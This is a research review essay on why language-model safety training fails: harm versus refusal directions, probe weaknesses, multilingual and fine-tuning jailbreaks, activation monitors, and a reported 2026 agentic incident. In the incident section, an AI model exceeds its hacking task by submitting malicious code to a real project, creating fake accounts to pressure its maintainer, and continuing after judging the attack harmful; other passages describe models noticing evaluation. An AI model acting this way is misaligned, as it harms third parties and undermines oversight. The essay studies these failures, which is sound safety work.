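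The task gives good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than push the model towards refusal, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. When the researchers added the refusal direction to a harmless request, the answer stayed "No", and they take this to mean that the model still judged the request harmless. But on harmful requests the same direction turned "Certainly" into "No", so it evidently makes negative words more likely regardless of the correct answer. The model could therefore have come to judge the harmless request harmful and still answered "No", because the direction strongly favoured that word.

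A commenter on the post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* made the related objection that answering "No" to a question about harm is not the same as declining to answer it, so the refusal direction may not have produced a real refusal. The authors replied that the direction is named for its function, which is to make the model produce words with a negative or refusing meaning in context. They suggested that "refusal" in a language model might be little more than producing such words. If so, this part of the mechanism is superficial in a fairly literal sense, even though the judgement that normally triggers it is not.

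The post also reports that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different directions have a common effect on whether a model refuses, although the directions they found differed considerably even between categories. Joad and colleagues read activations just before the reply, so their analysis would largely miss differences that appear only at the end of the request.

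### When refusal fails

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this had little effect on the internal harm signal. The models answered the requests, but their activations at the end of a harmful request still resembled those typical of harmful requests more than those typical of harmless ones.

Rewritten prompts that get past refusal generally weakened the refusal signal, but the harm signal remained strong for only some kinds of prompt. The researchers built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the model's own harm signal. On persuasive prompts that had led Qwen2 to comply, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. For the remaining quarter, either the model had not recognised the harm or the detector had failed to read the signal. Some safety failures may therefore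 occur because the model does not recognise the harm.

These results support the broken-routing account and fit the quick repair that Guo and colleagues reported using ten safety examples. But the survival of harm recognition doesn't show that safety training created anything deep. A model can learn to answer harmful requests without losing the ability to tell them from others. That ability may help it write the answers, since a request for malware and a request for a recipe need different replies. Recognition should therefore survive even if safety training had little to do with it.

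It is also uncertain where the connection breaks. According to the paper's project page, fine-tuning left the refusal signal largely unchanged too, so the break could come between that signal and the model's choice of words.

### Making a model reconsider

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the harm signal appears before the reply begins. *Any-Depth Alignment* looks for a harm signal later, when a model is already writing harmful text. The markers that open the assistant's turn normally appear once, just before the reply. In this study, the researchers inserted them again partway through the reply and let the model continue from there.

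Inserting the markers partway through a harmful reply often made the model stop and refuse. The researchers tested models by starting their replies with harmful text from a version of GPT that they had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. Without the markers, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue after 500 tokens of such text in at most 1.3% of cases on any of four sets of requests. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, refused in fewer than 25% of cases after 100 tokens. With the markers, its refusal rate rose to over 95%, even after 500 tokens, and most of the other well-aligned models also exceeded 95%. The researchers insert the markers at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, in a separate copy of the reply. If the copy produces no refusal within about 20 tokens, they discard it and the original reply continues.

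They then tested whether the activations at the inserted markers already distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones. They used 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, cut off each reply after 500 tokens, and recorded the activations every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples for training probes. The probes reached more than 99.5% accuracy on separate conversations. Always guessing "harmless" would have scored about 67%.

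Probes that read the last token of the reply, without inserted markers, did consistently worse. They also separated harmful from harmless cases less well as the reply grew longer, whereas probes at the markers improved. The information was evidently available to the network throughout, but probes could read it easily only where the model was about to begin a turn.

The researchers attribute this to ordinary refusal training. Each training example puts the same markers between a harmful request and its refusal, so the model learns to assess the conversation and refuse at that point. Inserting the markers later recreates the only situation in which it learned to do this. On this view, the mechanism comes from shallow training, yet it can respond to harm thousands of tokens into a reply. Token depth would then measure where the mechanism normally operates rather than how much text it can assess.

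That explains the refusals well. It also fits the argument by Lyu and colleagues that a model tends to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. A marker interrupts the text and makes the model generate a new opening. The inserted markers worked better in models that were better aligned to begin with, as this account predicts.

Refusal training is a less convincing explanation for the information that the probes detect. In a DeepSeek model that refused less reliably, the inserted markers often failed to produce a refusal, but a probe at the same markers still detected nearly all the harmful replies. If refusal training had put the information there, we would expect to find less of it in this model. Its training data probably included some refusals, so the comparison is not decisive, but it suggests that recognising harm and responding to it have partly separate origins.

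Probes at the markers may also be able to detect almost any property of a conversation. A marker is always the same token, so differences between its activations must come from the preceding text, which the model needs to take into account before it starts a reply. Activations at an ordinary word also depend heavily on the word itself and on what is likely to follow it. An inserted line break, which is also always the same token, was much less informative, so the marker's role evidently matters, but that role is to prepare for any kind of reply. If probes at the markers could identify a reply's topic or language equally well, their accuracy on harm would be weak evidence of a special effect of safety training. Repeating the measurement on base models would test the researchers' explanation more directly.

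### What probes read

If harmful examples contain words that harmless ones lack, a probe can tell them apart by detecting those words rather than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security*, using chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes were at least 98% accurate when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests. On requests from other datasets, accuracy was often below 50%, and for one probe on Llama 3.1 70B it fell from 99.4% to 0.4%.

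That last figure is much worse than guessing. The new test set contained only harmful requests, so the probe must have classified nearly all of them as harmless. This could happen even if the harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones would have, because a change of dataset can shift every score. The result shows that such a probe would be a bad detector, but not that the information is missing.

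A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, for instance by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a question about how to make one. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B that had been 99.5% accurate on the originals correctly classified only 20.6% of the new requests as harmless. Its accuracy rose to 96.0% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of these requests, so the probe had mostly learned to recognise the form of the harmful requests.

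Single words also affected the probes, which classified 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary as harmful. Probes on the first layer, where the network has done little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate on the original datasets.

None of this proves that the models lacked a better notion of harm. Training a probe on harmful questions and ordinary instructions doesn't teach it to ignore the form of a question, because form is a reliable clue in the training data. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm but that the probes fail to use this understanding. But this test was fairly easy, because it used some of the same datasets, which differ considerably in vocabulary and form.

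Maruyama, Pace and colleagues show in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* how misleading an uncontrolled probe can be. They computed directions for seven categories of harm in 39 checkpoints, which are versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in training. They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a shifted boundary doesn't affect it.

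The scores were high, around 0.9, even near the start of training, when the weights were still almost random. A network at that stage can't have learned to recognise harm, but it still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which activations come from alarming words.

When the researchers had a language model rewrite the test requests in different vocabulary, early scores for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed close to the maximum even before any training, so the rewriting had not removed every clue. The best control was the set of altered requests from Wang and colleagues, which keep the form of harmful requests but ask for something harmless. The untrained network scored close to chance on these, and scores rose during training. This is better evidence that the model gradually learns to distinguish harm, because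 neither the form of a request nor an untrained network's response to individual words is enough to score well.

These findings affect the earlier results to different degrees. The clusters found by Zhao and colleagues do not seem to be just a response to alarming words. Models often refuse harmless requests because they contain such words, yet these requests were closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the request. Differences in phrasing could still have contributed to the clusters. The reply inversion task is stronger evidence because it tests how a direction changes the model's answers. There is no obvious reason why a direction for phrasing would make a model say that baking a cake could cause harm.

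The probes in *Any-Depth Alignment* also did better than those Wang and colleagues criticise. After training on one collection of conversations, they detected nearly all harmful replies in four other test sets and rarely flagged harmless ones in eight benchmarks. But most of those benchmarks test mathematics, coding or general knowledge, where replies look very little like harmful ones. A harder test would use harmless replies that cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, such as a news report about a poisoning, and take the same form.

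### Does recognition come from pretraining?

The rising scores on the matched requests suggest that Olmo learned most of its ability to recognise harm before safety training. This is plausible because a model that represents which acts are harmful should be better at predicting news reports, laws and arguments about crime.

Maruyama, Pace and colleagues also tested whether directions from earlier checkpoints could affect the finished chat model. Directions from the start of pretraining mostly made its output incoherent. Those from about 100,000 training steps onwards changed its refusal rate predictably but modestly. Directions from any stage of post-training worked much better, and the directions themselves changed most between the base model and the first stage of post-training. So pretraining seems to supply a usable harm signal, and post-training changes it and makes refusal much more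 sensitive to it.

Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) found a similar division between what a model represents and how it behaves when they compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Post-training hardly changed where the models stored facts. A direction that separated true from false statements was also very similar in both versions, and worked when the researchers transferred it from one to the other.

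The refusal direction behaved differently. In these models and two others, directions from a post-trained model could influence refusal in its base model, but directions from the base model had little effect on the post-trained one. Du and colleagues computed these directions by contrasting harmful requests with ordinary instructions. A base model has no strong tendency to refuse, so its direction probably reflects the content or wording of the requests more than any decision to refuse, which may be why it has little effect on the post-trained model. The transfer from post-trained model to base model fits the earlier finding that a base model can continue a refusal once it is made to start one.

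This is indirect evidence about harm, because Du and colleagues did not examine harm recognition separately from refusal. The survival of a truthfulness direction makes it more plausible that other judgements about content also carry over from pretraining, but harm could be an exception. Wang and colleagues compared probes for harm on base and chat models and found similar accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset, for example 45.7% for the base version of Qwen 2.5 14B and 43.4% for the chat version. Safety training had not made it easier for their probes to distinguish harmful from harmless content, but the probes relied too much on wording for this result to be conclusive.

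If the ability to recognise harm comes mainly from pretraining, it isn't evidence that safety training is deep. It would instead support the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for this kind of knowledge. A safety mechanism can involve a lot of computation deep in the network even if safety training added only the last connection.

### Recognition without control

Information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. Base models presumably have whatever harm recognition pretraining provides, yet when Qi and colleagues tested two of them without supplying the opening of the answer, both gave harmful answers to most harmful requests. Laubrock's study of authorship found the same gap between the information in a network and its behaviour.

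Showing that recognition is part of a safety mechanism requires changing it and checking whether refusal changes too, which it does in working chat models. Adding the harmfulness direction to a model's activations produced refusals in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, and sometimes raised Olmo's refusal rate to nearly 100%. Subtracting it from Olmo's activations lowered refusal only modestly, from a starting rate of about 31% on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The researchers infer that harm recognition is one of several inputs to refusal, which would also explain why models refuse some requests that their activations represent as harmless.

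Strengthening the harm signal does not easily repair failed refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a monitor that read this signal in a small Qwen model caught every harmful prompt in the test without false alarms, but adding the signal back to the model's activations made it refuse many harmless requests too. This is expected if a fixed addition raises the harm score of every request. A repair would have to make refusal depend on the signal each request already produces. *HARC* (2026), a training method that links the harm and refusal directions, aims to do this.

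Another option is to leave the model unchanged and have a separate monitor act on the information in its activations. Anthropic has begun to do this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could help safety within months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may reveal less about what they are doing. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on tools for translating internal activity into words, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

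*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind. One language model turns an activation into a written description, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Unlike a probe, the tool needs no labelled examples of harm, so it can't pick up accidental differences between a harmful dataset and a harmless one. But training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and a description can be accurate about information that doesn't influence the model's behaviour. When the researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it indicated that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested without its output mentioning this. They checked such findings with independent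 methods.

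## Does safety training fail because new situations differ from its examples?

Safety training could change a model thoroughly and still fail often if its examples cover only some of the situations the model later encounters. This is the narrow-coverage account, which does not concern the model's layers or positions in a reply.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Wei and colleagues distinguished two causes of failure in safety training, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete when a prompt combines a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that the model can't follow if it refuses. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but they also penalise models for refusing harmless instructions.

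Mismatched generalisation can occur even without such a conflict, when the model can handle a language, format or subject that safety training left out. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the distinction and treats the mismatch as a form of overfitting to the patterns in the safety examples.

Suppose a model refuses whenever *s* is greater than *u*, where *s* is the push towards refusal that safety training has attached to an input and *u* is the push towards doing as the prompt asks. A plain harmful request might have *s* = 6 and *u* = 4, so the model refuses. It would comply if competing objectives raised *u* to 8 while *s* stayed at 6, or if mismatched generalisation lowered *s* to 1 while *u* stayed at 4.

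If competing objectives are the cause, a model can fail on requests that closely resemble its safety examples, and training it to follow instructions more strictly should make it fail more often. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, adding safety examples of the neglected kind should fix the failure, and inputs the model can't handle at all should lead to little harm. Both causes can affect the same prompt, since an unusual instruction may raise *u* and also make the request unlike anything in the safety data.

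### An artificial language with unsafe requests

Nobody outside a developer knows exactly what its safety examples covered. Jain, Lubana and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a language and training small models on it from scratch (*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, 2024).

An input in this language combines task tokens, which act like verbs such as "design", with text tokens, which represent what the task applies to. Whether the input is safe depends on the combination. Designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a cycle or giving the history of bombs is not. A grammar generates the text tokens by expanding abstract symbols step by step, and each task token stands for a fixed one-to-one substitution of tokens, so the correct output is always known. The researchers marked some branches of the grammar as mostly safe and others as mostly unsafe, and chose which tasks would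 count as unsafe in each. They trained a model first on the language, then to carry out tasks, and finally to output a single "null" token, which served as a refusal, whenever the combination was unsafe.

They then looked at how this last stage had changed the weights. W is a weight matrix before safety training, and ΔW is the change to it. In the last layers, the output of ΔW lay mostly in directions that W hardly used. ΔW also responded much more strongly to unsafe inputs than to safe ones, on which it had almost no effect.

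An example with two numbers shows how such a change can work. Suppose W turns the input (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, 0), and safety training adds ΔW, which turns (*a*, *b*) into (0, *b*). A safe input such as (3, 0) gives (3, 0) both before and after training. An unsafe input such as (3, 2) gives (3, 0) before training and (3, 2) after it. Later parts of the network can use the second number as a signal to refuse, while the model's behavior on safe inputs stays the same.

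Accordingly, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters of activations, which were further apart after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues also scaled up ΔW in the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. This made the model harder to jailbreak and preserved its performance on safe inputs, which is evidence that ΔW causes the refusals.

The researchers imitated mismatched generalisation by giving some tasks a second token with the same meaning and leaving it out of the safety examples, as a developer might leave out a language. They imitated competing objectives by asking for a safe and an unsafe task in the same input. In one DPO model, the two versions of this mixed input succeeded 31.5% and 97.2% of the time. Among the inputs that succeeded, the more effective types had activations closer to those of safe inputs, and ΔW had no noticeable effect on the successful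 inputs. In the example above, such an input would be something like (3, 0.1), which comes out looking safe.

Mismatched generalisation predicts this result. Competing objectives seems to predict instead that the safety signal appears as usual and the other instruction outweighs it. But the paper defines an unsafe input as one with two unsafe tasks, so the mixed inputs were also new to the model, and the experiment may have tested narrow training coverage twice.

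Jain and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 ordinary-language instructions with a similar structure. Safe and unsafe instructions again formed separate clusters in the chat models, and the weights again changed largely in directions that the base models' weights hardly used. Because they compared each chat model with its base model, the changes reflect all of post-training, not just safety training. The main analysis of inputs that evade refusal used only the artificial language.

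Zhao and colleagues found a harm signal in models that answered harmful requests, which appears to conflict with this result, but they found it at the end of the user's request. Jain and colleagues measured activations where the model begins its output. At the equivalent position, Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmful requests that models answered resembled harmless ones.

The artificial language also gives a model little reason to learn to recognise harm separately from learning to refuse it. The experimenters chose which combinations counted as unsafe, and that choice didn't affect the correct output until safety training began. Ordinary pretraining text, by contrast, often discusses harm. A model trained on the artificial language would learn recognition and refusal at the same time, so it would probably lose both together.

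### Languages with less training data

Safety examples are mostly in a few languages, so translating requests is a natural way to test coverage in real models. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) paired each of 385 harmful English requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length, such as a request for a letter encouraging peace instead of violence. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages, sorted all 18 languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for them, and tested chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

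Llama complied with about 8% of the harmful requests in the top tier of languages, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese, and with 97% to 100% in Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba. Refusal rates fell unevenly. Hindi and Swahili are both in the third tier, but Llama complied with only 15% of requests in Hindi, while Qwen and Aya complied with 96% and 95% in Swahili.

The researchers trained probes to tell the harmful requests from their harmless partners. In the top three tiers, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, so they could detect harm even under conditions where the models often complied. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUROC fell towards chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that models fail in many cases because the information they have about harm doesn't trigger refusal, and in the languages with the least data because the information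 itself degrades.

The researchers fitted a refusal direction that was meant to work across languages and measured how far it separated harmful from harmless requests. For Qwen, the gap was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages, so the direction was largely shared. In Swahili, the gap was near zero in all three models, although probes could still detect harm in languages of Swahili's tier. We would expect this if the model has the information but not in the form that refusal depends on.

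The directions that carried harm in English were 40 to 65 degrees from those in the top tier of languages and 85 to 90 degrees from those in the bottom tier. The angle matters because a signal of strength 10 contributes 5 along a direction 60 degrees away, but only about 0.9 along one 85 degrees away. But unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so probes that had learned only noise would give the same angle as the bottom tier. The probes for some bottom-tier languages were close to having learned only noise.

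Both halves of the conclusion have weak points. The paired requests differ in their harmful words, so the probes may have learned to recognise those words, like the probes that Wang and colleagues criticised. The compliance rates in the bottom tier are also doubtful. After checking each reply's language, characters and length, the researchers counted it as compliance unless a classifier labelled it a refusal. A fluent reply from a model that had misunderstood the request would therefore count. If a model can't tell a Yoruba request for violence from one for peace, it probably can't give much help with the violence either. That would be a failure of comprehension, not mismatched generalisation, which concerns inputs that the model understands.

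The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers changed the script of the translated prompts, compliance depended more on the original script than on the language's tier. For some languages, the models refused more often than they did in English. Unfamiliar input can evidently make a model more likely to refuse as well as less likely.

### Harm that lies in the consequences

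A request can also be unusual because nothing in it sounds harmful. Someone might ask how to clean a bathroom faster and attach a photograph of two products that give off toxic gas when mixed. The person means no harm, and a good answer depends on noticing that they might mix the products.

For *OOD-MMSafe*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 455 pairs of images and innocent-sounding questions with a hidden hazard of this sort. They also rewrote the questions to state a malicious intention. In a further test, they gave models the original question with a written safety policy for the relevant category of harm. The table gives the share of cases in which a model failed to identify the risk.

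| Model | Original question | Malicious intention stated | Original question with safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.6% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 67.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models in late 2025, almost always noticed a stated intention but missed about a third of the hidden hazards, which fits the view that safety training had concentrated on bad intentions. The last column suggests that most of the failures did not come from a lack of knowledge, since a written policy was enough to correct them. But each policy was specific to the category of harm, which gave the model a hint about what to look for. The first column also overstates how often these models would miss hazards in ordinary use, because the researchers had selected cases on which leading models failed.

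Wen and colleagues then tested whether ordinary preference training helps by applying DPO to three open models. In the oldest, LLaVA 1.5 7B, DPO lowered the rate of missed risks by 38.9 percentage points when the intention was stated, but by only 14.1 points when the hazard was hidden. In Qwen3-VL 4B, the most capable of the three, the share of hidden hazards missed rose from 67.5% to 69.0% after training on one preference dataset and to 78.7% after training on another.

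The researchers compared token probabilities before and after DPO and sorted the tokens that had shifted most by part of speech. In more capable models, more of these tokens were related to formatting. Punctuation made up 56.1% of them in Qwen3-VL. When the researchers supplied a written policy instead of training the model, the shift involved more content words. They argue that a capable model may already produce better reasoning than the replies in a fixed dataset contain, so training on the dataset mostly teaches it their layout.

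This is a form of superficial alignment that gets worse as models improve, but the evidence for that trend is thin because it comes from only three models, which differ in design. The 56.1% is also a share, not an amount. If a capable model already writes much the same content as the preferred replies, training has little left to change except the format, so punctuation would dominate even if training affected format no more than before. That would explain the share, but not why the model got worse at noticing hazards.

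If safety training fails because its examples leave out some kinds of situation, adding examples of those kinds should help, and it did. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on 5,000 ordinary safety examples and 1,583 with hidden consequences. When they rewarded the model both for the quality of its finished answer and for writing as it would if shown the safety policy, it missed only 5.7% of the hazards. When they rewarded only the quality of the answer, it missed 28.0%, so the training method mattered as well as the examples. The new examples came from the same process as the test questions, which makes the test easier. Every test question also contains a hazard, so a model that had learned to warn about everything would do well at identifying risks.

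### An attack on a real software project

Work by agents differs even more from a typical safety example, because a model may take hundreds of steps towards a goal without anyone making a harmful request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, came across such a case in July 2026 while testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. AISI had told the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

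Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst of these, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

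In its written reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. This suggested that it attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the test. To check this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the model's own summary of its work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another model simulating the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

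With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

If the model had attacked only because it misjudged the target, its attacks should have become rarer as its answers became more accurate. They did not, which fits failed control better than failed recognition. The last result also fits failed control. The model was able to stop, since an explicit prohibition nearly always stopped it, but the facts that led it to call the attack harmful when asked were not enough to stop it. This resembles the earlier cases in which commercial models refused in words while attempting the forbidden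 action through their tools.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, but not in the other models.

None of this establishes what the models computed while they were attacking. A question about harm directs the model to evidence that it may not have used until then, so Mythos 5 could have judged the attack harmful only because somebody asked. The written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, but a model can represent something without writing it down. The maintainer in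 the replays was also simulated, so a model that noticed this would have been right to expect no real harm, although the researchers doubt that this affected their main findings about Mythos 5.

The task may also have distorted Mythos 5's judgement. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, all of them for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Most often, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, which would be a case of competing objectives. They also suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would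 be mismatched generalisation. Without details of the training, they could not decide between these explanations.

Activations would be better evidence than behaviour here. If they carried a signal throughout the task that the target was real and the attack harmful, and strengthening that signal did not change what the model did, then the model had recognised the harm but this recognition had failed to control its actions. If the signal appeared only after somebody asked about harm, the model had not recognised the harm while acting.

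The researchers also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, though Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, made such attempts in 0.3% and 0% of runs. Better training may explain the drop, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. If the newer models behave well because the scenarios look like tests, their safety training still has a coverage problem, and simulated scenarios are a poor way to find it.

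## Does further fine-tuning return a model to its pretrained behaviour?

Further fine-tuning can make a model comply even with plain requests it used to refuse, which narrow coverage doesn't explain. Ji and colleagues attribute this to elasticity, their term for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. If they are right, a model that loses its safety should behave like its base model.

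### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. A standard coding method stores each token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3. Training that improves prediction therefore shortens the compressed text. Ji and colleagues treat pretraining and alignment as compressing several datasets with one model of limited size. The total compressed size is smallest when the model fits the largest dataset well, even if it fits smaller ones worse as a result.

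Their main theorem concerns a pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂, and a still smaller set D₃ of later fine-tuning examples. Let *k* be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. As D₃ grows, the code length changes for both of the other datasets, at rates related by

(rate of change for D₂) ≈ constant × *k* × (rate of change for D₁)

For example, with a trillion tokens of pretraining text and a billion tokens of alignment data, *k* is 1,000. If the constant is 1 and fine-tuning adds 0.001 bits per token to the code for pretraining text, it should add about 1 bit per token to the code for alignment data, which halves the probability of each token. The model would predict ordinary text almost as well as before, but a typical 20-token refusal would become about a million times less likely.

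The proof assumes that the datasets are independent, that the probabilities of their continuations all follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, that *k* is very large, and that D₃ is tiny compared with D₂. It also assumes a single model trained on all three datasets together, which leaves out the order of training. The probability such a model gives a continuation is an average over the datasets, weighted by their size. If harmful requests were equally common in the pretraining and alignment data, and only the alignment data answered them with refusals, a model with *k* = 1,000 would refuse about one in 1,001 of them, so safety training would hardly have worked even before further fine-tuning. Real chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, presumably in part because the refusals came last in their training.

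The theorem is also better evidence for the ratio than for the direction of the change. Ji and colleagues measure compression as a constant minus the code length, and prove that this measure rises for both datasets as D₃ grows. A rise means a shorter code, and so better compression, but they interpret it as worse compression. The claim that fine-tuning damages alignment more than it damages pretraining therefore depends on their experiments.

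### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues predict that a pretrained model will resist alignment, so training it back towards an earlier state should be easier than training it forward. To test this, they fine-tuned three Llama base models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers counted as going back, and the reverse counted as going forward.

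Training a model back towards an earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss than training it forward to a later one in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and third checkpoints of Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions, for example, the loss was 0.167 going back and 0.235 going forward. The gap was smaller on safety data, ranging from 0.3% to 5.4% for the two Llama 2 models and from 3% to 17% for Llama 3 8B.

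The direction is consistent, but the two losses come from different texts. A model's loss on a set of answers has two parts:

loss = (unpredictability of the answers) + KL(answers ‖ model)

A checkpoint's loss on another checkpoint's answers is the generating checkpoint's own loss on those answers plus the divergence between the two. Suppose the generating checkpoint's own loss is 0.15 for the earlier checkpoint's answers and 0.20 for the later one's, and the divergence is 0.02 in both directions. The total loss is then 0.17 going back and 0.22 going forward, even though the change is the same size in both directions. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would remove this difference. Going back may also be easier because the later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier state.

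The second prediction, rebound, is that a model with more alignment training deteriorates faster when it is later trained towards the opposite behaviour. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (either favourable film reviews or safe replies), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models given more positive data scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower than those of models given less. The decline slowed after the first few negative examples, which the researchers attribute to the models having come close to their pretrained behaviour.

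A simple return to the base model would explain the faster fall but not the worse final score. If two models score 8 and 4 points above the base model, and each round of negative training halves those leads, the leads shrink to 4 and 2, then to 2 and 1. The model that started higher falls faster but never drops below the other. The order can reverse only if two models with the same score respond differently to the same negative data because of how much positive data each saw earlier. Rebound is therefore evidence that the earlier training had a lasting effect, though an unwelcome one. Huang and colleagues found a more welcome effect, in which models with more earlier safety training became safe again faster.

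Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, rebound was stronger in the larger ones. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text, up to 3 trillion tokens. This fits the theory, but the TinyLlama versions pretrained on more text also had more training steps and predict language better, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

The effect of training order is even harder to rule out. Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned on negative film reviews before positive ones and still found rebound, so it doesn't depend on the positive stage coming first. But pretraining was always both the largest and the earliest stage. Size can't be all that matters, because safety training uses a small dataset late in training and still overrides behaviour learned from a far larger one. A cleaner test would vary the amount of distinct pretraining text while keeping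 the number of training steps the same.

### Measuring the distance to the base model

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models move back towards their pretrained behaviour in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset, selecting either the examples with the largest gradients, examples with mid-sized gradients, or a random sample. The table gives the KL divergence of each fine-tuned model from its base and chat versions.

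| Chat model | Examples | Divergence from base version | Divergence from chat version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

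Before fine-tuning, the attack success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. In both families, the models that lost more safety were closer to the base version and further from the chat version, as elasticity predicts. But Llama lost safety long before it returned to the base version, and even the least safe Llama model was much closer to the chat version than to the base.

The movement toward the base model may also have had little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, where the chat model's wordy style differed from the brief target answers. Losing that style could bring a model's outputs closer to the base model's while something else weakened its refusals.

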